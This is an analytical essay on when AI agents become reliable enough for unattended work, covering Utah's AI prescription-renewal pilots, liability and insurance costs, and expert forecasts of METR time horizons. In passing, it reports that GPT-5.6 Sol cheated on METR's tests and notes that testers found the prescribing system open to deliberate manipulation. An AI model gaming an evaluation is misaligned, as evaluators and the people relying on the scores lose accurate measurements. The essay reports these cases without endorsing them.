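In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

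The 97% figure probably overstates the rate of agreement. Second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first doctor had disagreed, so their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the cases that the first doctor approved, they would probably have objected to some.

The remaining 3% isn't a failure rate either, because a doctor who asks for a blood test hasn't found that the renewal would harm the patient. State officials told the licensing board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it also shows how hard it is to demonstrate 99.9% reliability when the graders disagree in several cases out of a hundred.

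The system sent the other 28% of cases to doctors, who found about three in ten of these referrals unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's AI office as saying it welcomes this overcaution and isn't "rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but the earlier results would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

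About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately try to manipulate the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

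All this comes from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which should provide stronger evidence than several more months of the company's figures.

### Objections and further approvals

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licenses, complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter and asked the state to suspend the program. They argued that a prescription renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor still reviewed every case.

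That answer works for Phase One but not for the later phases. Doctronic's better argument is that delays also harm patients. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. These figures come from the seller, and they don't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. Still, Doctronic should be compared with the care patients now get, which can mean running out of pills or having a doctor renew the prescription without speaking to them.

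The state continued the program but responded to the objections by forming a working group with the board and, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), dropping two drugs from the list.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarizes three more health pilots that Utah approved in October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments. HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

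Nolla's system can start a new treatment, which Doctronic's can't, but doctors will check fewer of its cases. They will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 within about a week. After that, they will review at least 10% each month. If they find no failures among the first 500 patients, that would support a failure rate of at most about 0.6%. Fewer checks are easier to justify for Nolla because it is allowed to prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, while Doctronic's original list included blood thinners. Nolla also met the licensing board before the approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

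Utah has about 40 more proposals to assess. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, warns of "scope creep", in which approval of a narrow use soon leads to a much broader one. This is a reason to expect later approvals in Utah to come more easily than the first, unless a patient is badly hurt. Utah's example is weak evidence about other places, since Doctronic chose the state partly because its program for testing AI was the most mature.

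### Who pays for a mistake

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it harms the patient. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts to decide.

Utah's contract with Doctronic settles only part of the liability question. The state promises not to discipline Doctronic's doctors for serving as the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorized. But the contract leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, which must also cover any claims against the two state offices involved. The contract requires the company to have the financial resources to operate responsibly but doesn't mention insurance.

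Doctronic bought malpractice insurance anyway. According to Becker's, the policy holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. Mello raised this conflict in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state now lists updating the terms to clarify liability among its improvements to the program.

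Who pays for harm affects how reliable the system has to be before selling it makes sense. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Suppose a harmful renewal leads to an average claim of $100,000. If the company pays every claim, its fees cover them only if it harms at most one patient in 25,000 renewals (4 / 100,000), which is more than four nines of reliability. If patients bear the loss, the company's finances set no minimum reliability. A change in the liability rule could therefore delay the sale of the same system by years.

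Insurance can link the deployment date to the demonstration date. An insurer for the payments company doesn't know the agent's true failure rate, so it might cautiously price the policy at the highest rate that the trial leaves open. For 10,000 payments a year, a $20,000 loss per failure and $600,000 in savings, the result would be:

| Payments tested without a loss | Failure rate the insurer assumes | Yearly premium, before the insurer's costs and profit | Savings left |
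|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $2,000,000 | −$1,400,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $600,000 | $0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $60,000 | $540,000 |

The company couldn't afford the policy after only 300 clean payments, even if the agent were nearly perfect. Extending the test from 1,000 payments to 3,000 pays for itself by cutting premiums by $400,000 a year.

A real insurer might charge less to win customers, or refuse to cover agents at any price. The table also leaves out the risk of many customers having losses at once. If 100 of an insurer's customers use the same model, one new kind of forgery could cause losses at all of them in the same week. The insurer may therefore want a cap on each claim, or proof that the bank will refuse payments above a daily total.

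### Releasing an agent before the proof

A company that doesn't need insurance or a permit can release its agent whenever it likes. Suppose the payments company thinks there is an 80% chance that its agent loses 0.05% of payments, which is within the limit, and a 20% chance that it loses 0.5%. The agent would earn the company $500,000 a year after losses at the lower rate and cost it $400,000 a year at the higher rate. Releasing the agent now would therefore gain the company $320,000 a year on average, despite the 20% chance that the agent's losses are five times the company's own limit.

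A four-month trial in which clerks still do the work would also cost a firm about $167,000 in lost gains if the agent is better than the clerks. A firm can therefore sensibly deploy before it has proof, and a forecaster who assumes that every firm waits for 95% confidence will sometimes predict deployment too late.

The company can reduce the risk by deciding in advance when to withdraw the agent. If it does so after three lost payments in the first 1,000 (about five weeks of payments), it has an 88% chance of withdrawing the worse agent and about a 1% chance of withdrawing the better one. The three losses would cost $60,000. The rule works only if the company notices a lost payment within days.

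A stopping rule is much harder to defend for prescriptions, because the third failure would mean a third patient harmed. Those patients would have carried the risk while the company collected the fees. Utah's Phase One avoids this by having a doctor catch the mistakes while the state counts them, but this delays the savings that automation is supposed to bring.

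## Expert forecasts and how to combine the estimates

The payments company needs a date to plan around, whether it waits for full approval or releases its agent early. It can check its own estimate against other people's forecasts, but most of those are about software or AI research. Some are also worded so loosely that two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

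"Will AI agents be reliable enough to pay suppliers by 2030?" is a question of this kind, because it leaves open both the failure rate and which of the three dates it means. A forecaster can fix it by specifying seven things:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Paying supplier invoices, including checks of bank details |
| Conditions | Real invoices and real money, with nobody approving each payment |
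| Failure rate | At most 0.1% of payments lost for good |
| Exposure | 10,000 consecutive payments |
| Evidence | Complete payment records, reconciled three months after the last payment |
| Judge | An outside auditor whom the agent's vendor doesn't pay |
| Date | 31 December 2030 |

The question then becomes: "By 31 December 2030, will an outside auditor confirm that an AI agent issued 10,000 consecutive supplier payments, without a person approving each one, and permanently lost at most four of them?" An agent that loses payments at exactly the 0.1% limit would lose ten on average and have only a 3% chance of losing four or fewer, so a yes would be good evidence that the agent meets the limit.

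This question is about the demonstration date. For the deployment date, the forecaster could require 20 companies to have used such agents for six months without a suspension. Either version could resolve as no because no auditor published a report, even if many agents qualified. The company can avoid that problem by forecasting its own agent and naming its own auditor.

Even a clearly worded question can depend on a small difference in measurement. *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, depends on whether METR estimates an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, so a yes rests on a margin of six minutes. METR's software fix in March had moved some horizons by much more than that. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors complains that many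 people overstate the precision of its measurements.

The judge may also be unable to give a usable number, as METR was when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A question about time horizons should specify how to treat cheating, which set of tasks counts, and how the question resolves if METR stops publishing the figure.

Professional surveys can have similar problems. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy experts and staff at AI companies. It also surveys the public and "superforecasters", whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines by their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. LEAP asked respondents to estimate what share of panelists would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism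 Forum, the published report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was sure that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even if she thought those people would be wrong.

### Forecasts of an eight-hour horizon

The closest large survey to the company's question is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast METR's 80% horizon for software tasks, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table gives each group's median:

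| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year by which an 8-hour horizon is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two medians imply very different growth rates. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but reaching 8 hours during 2030 would then mean doubling only every 29 to 39 months. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

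The short-term forecasts went out of date almost immediately. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that was close to what the experts expected for the end of the year.

The eight-hour forecast may be out of date too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers METR's November update, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the log-logistic curve used for the payments agent gives an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is what the median expert expected by 2030. This calculation assumes that the curve has the same slope on the new tasks, which is far from certain.

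Other forecasts of time horizons add little. The forecasting site Metaculus (2025) had a question about when a Google model of roughly Gemini 2.5 Pro's size would reach an 8-hour horizon at 80%. The median was July 2029, but only one person had made a forecast.

All these forecasts are for 80% success, but the payments company needs 99.9%. On the log-logistic curve, an agent that completes 99.9% of one-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of nearly 600 hours, about six doublings beyond eight hours. If horizons doubled as slowly as the experts' two medians imply, agents would reach that horizon between 2045 and 2050. At four months per doubling, they would reach it about two years after reaching eight hours. The survey is therefore of little use to the company unless the company decides which growth rate to believe.

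The Forecasting Research Institute's later rounds covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The restriction forecast could matter to the company, since it can't buy a model that a government has blocked. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* is about possible benefits.

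### Forecasts of an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as AI that an AI company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

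Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one. A payments agent with a one-year 80% horizon, or 2,000 working hours, would fail on about 0.01% of one-hour tasks under constant hazard, 0.03% under the log-logistic curve and 0.23% under the Weibull curve. It would meet the company's limit under the first two, so the automated-coder date is a more useful comparison than a forecast of an eight-hour horizon.

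In August, the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't rely on time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that:

- uplift is now 2
- the gain above 1 doubles every five months
- an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

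The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives about May 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The estimate of present uplift is also uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered its own result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

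Their colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered both figures from the model's 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and voluntary pauses.

An AI that automates coding could still be a bad payments agent. Programmers can test code and try again, so a company might replace its engineers with AI that often fails on the first attempt. A payments agent would have the fairly easy job of checking invoices, but it couldn't retry a payment that had gone to a fraudster. Forecasts can also depend heavily on how easily the work can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that AI will reach a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026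 on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, but gives slightly less than a 30% chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasting panels have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three, so GPT-5.2 increased the number of problems solved by any model by only two.

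The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI achieved that score in July 2025. The institute found similar underestimates for three older benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems.

Prediction markets and specialists both underestimated AI progress. When GPT-5 held the record for the longest 50% time horizon, at 2 hours 17 minutes, traders in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gave a 22% chance to a horizon of 16 hours or more. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is in that range. Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and by February she considered those about software "much too conservative". The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential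 RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

The most aggressive forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid development. Naam argues that the shortfall is much larger for real work inside AI companies and is growing.

A benchmark forecast can be checked as soon as someone runs a new model on the test. Deployment also depends on rare failures, proof of reliability, and approval. Panels that underestimated benchmark scores may therefore still predict autonomous deployment too early, as forecasters did with driverless cars.

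Recent results show that a high-scoring model can still be far from reliable. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says the model answered 62.5% of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success on each attempt would be expected to do so on 99.5% of the questions. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, describes a harder test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with realistic tasks in 11 fields. The best agent completed 12% of the tasks overall. In finance, where agents have to find information among thousands of files, only one model scored above zero.

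The panels' forecasting record is a good reason for the company to use measured trends instead of a panel's median for the performance date, but it is not a reason to shorten the time allowed for testing or approval.

### The combined forecast for payments

The company's central forecast adds up four steps. Every input is an assumption, and some have much better support than others.

| Step | Assumption | Date |
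|---|---|---|
| Agents complete 99.9% of one-hour benchmark tasks | Log-logistic curve, horizon doubling every four months | September 2028 |
| They do the same on real invoices | Horizons are ten times shorter on real work, which adds 13 months | October 2029 |
| The company demonstrates it | 3,000 payments without a loss, which takes four months | February 2030 |
| The agent starts unattended work | Approval takes nine months | November 2030 |

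METR's November results support the first step. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the trend behind it predicted a 50% horizon of about 43 hours by early September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The reported horizon of a work week is very close to that. Faisal also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, but using it would move the combined date only three or four months earlier.

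The second step is much less certain. OpenAI's results on its own research tasks imply a horizon about 25 times shorter than the benchmark trend, but invoice work is probably easier than AI research. The factor of ten is a compromise between 25 and no gap.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Input | Favorable assumption | Start date | Unfavorable assumption | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
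| Doubling time | 3 months | December 2029 | 7 months | August 2033 |
| Horizon on real invoices | Same as on benchmarks | October 2029 | 100 times shorter | January 2032 |
| Success curve | Constant hazard | March 2030 | Weibull | April 2032 |
| Approval | Finished during the trial | February 2030 | Two years | February 2032 |
| Testing | One month, with strong prior evidence | August 2030 | Wait for an agent ten times better, then test for four months | February 2032 |
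| Failures that lose money | One in ten | August 2029 | All (central forecast) | November 2030 |

Varying the doubling time changes the forecast date the most, by nearly four years in total. The forecast needs almost 11 doublings, so each month added to the doubling time delays the date by about 11 months. But the seven-month doubling time is the long-run rate since 2019, and recent growth has been much faster. Varying the doubling time only within METR's 95% interval for models since 2023 changes the date by about a year and a half in total, less than the curve or the real-work gap does.

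The four months for testing are optimistic, because an agent that had only just reached the limit in October 2029 would almost certainly fail the trial. A careful company should expect something closer to the unfavorable row for testing.

### From dates to probabilities

The company can turn this spread into probabilities by giving each possible value a weight and calculating the date for every combination. For example, it might give the log-logistic curve 50%, the Weibull 40% and constant hazard only 10%, because constant hazard fits recent models badly. For the doubling time, the real-work gap and the total delay after agents are good enough (4, 13 or 28 months), it might give the central value 50% and each alternative 25%.

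These combinations all put deployment before 2040, which is far too confident. Agents might never achieve 99.9% on this work, AI companies might slow down, or the board might refuse. The company therefore assigns a 20% chance to something outside the calculation preventing deployment before 2036, and multiplies the other probabilities by 0.8.

| Unattended payments by the end of | If every failure loses money | If checks stop 90% of losses |
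|---|---|---|
| 2028 | under 5% | 15% |
| 2030 | 30% | 60% |
| 2032 | 60% | 75% |
| 2035 | 75% | 80% |

Without checks, the median date is in 2032, more than a year later than the central forecast. Part of the difference comes from the 20% set aside, and part from the slow assumptions, which delay the date by more than the fast ones advance it. Checks have a larger effect than almost anything the company could learn about AI progress. They double the chance of deployment by 2030, and the company can start building them now.

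The weights are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. Setting aside a third instead of a fifth would lower every figure by about a sixth. The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, which they may not be. If real invoices are much harder than benchmarks, agents may also improve more slowly on them, as the OpenAI data suggest for research. The slowest outcomes would then be more likely than the table implies.

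Using the six-year wait for driverless cars as a base rate puts deployment at the end of 2032. The table gives a 40% chance of a longer wait without checks and 25% with them, so neither set of estimates is obviously overconfident by that standard. The automated-coder forecasts are earlier, but they don't include time for testing or approval at a payments company.

### What should change the forecast

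The central forecast implies that the best agents available in November 2026 would fail on about 16% of the company's invoices, which the company can check with its invoice trial. The table shows how the trial result and other observations should change the November 2030 date.

| Observation | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails on 7% of invoices in the trial | Earlier | 6 months |
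| The agent fails on 30% | Later | 5 months |
| A clerk can take the predictable failures, leaving a 2% failure rate on the rest | Earlier, for the invoices the agent keeps | 14 months |
| Checks stop 90% of losses | Earlier | 15 months |
| Horizons start doubling every two months | Earlier | 17 months |
| New models stop reducing failures on the company's invoices for a year | Later | At least 12 months |
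| The trial has two lost payments, and the company had planned for them | Later | 4 months |
| The auditor, insurer and board review the evidence during the trial | Earlier | Up to 9 months |
| Approval takes two years, for instance after a large fraud at another firm | Later | 15 months |

Some of these adjustments overlap, so the company shouldn't just add them up. A low failure rate on its own invoices may mean that the real-work gap is smaller than assumed, and counting both would move the date twice for the same reason. When the company's results on its own invoices disagree with METR's chart, the invoice results should count for more. If a new model doubles the time horizon but fails on the same share of invoices, the company has no reason to bring its date forward.
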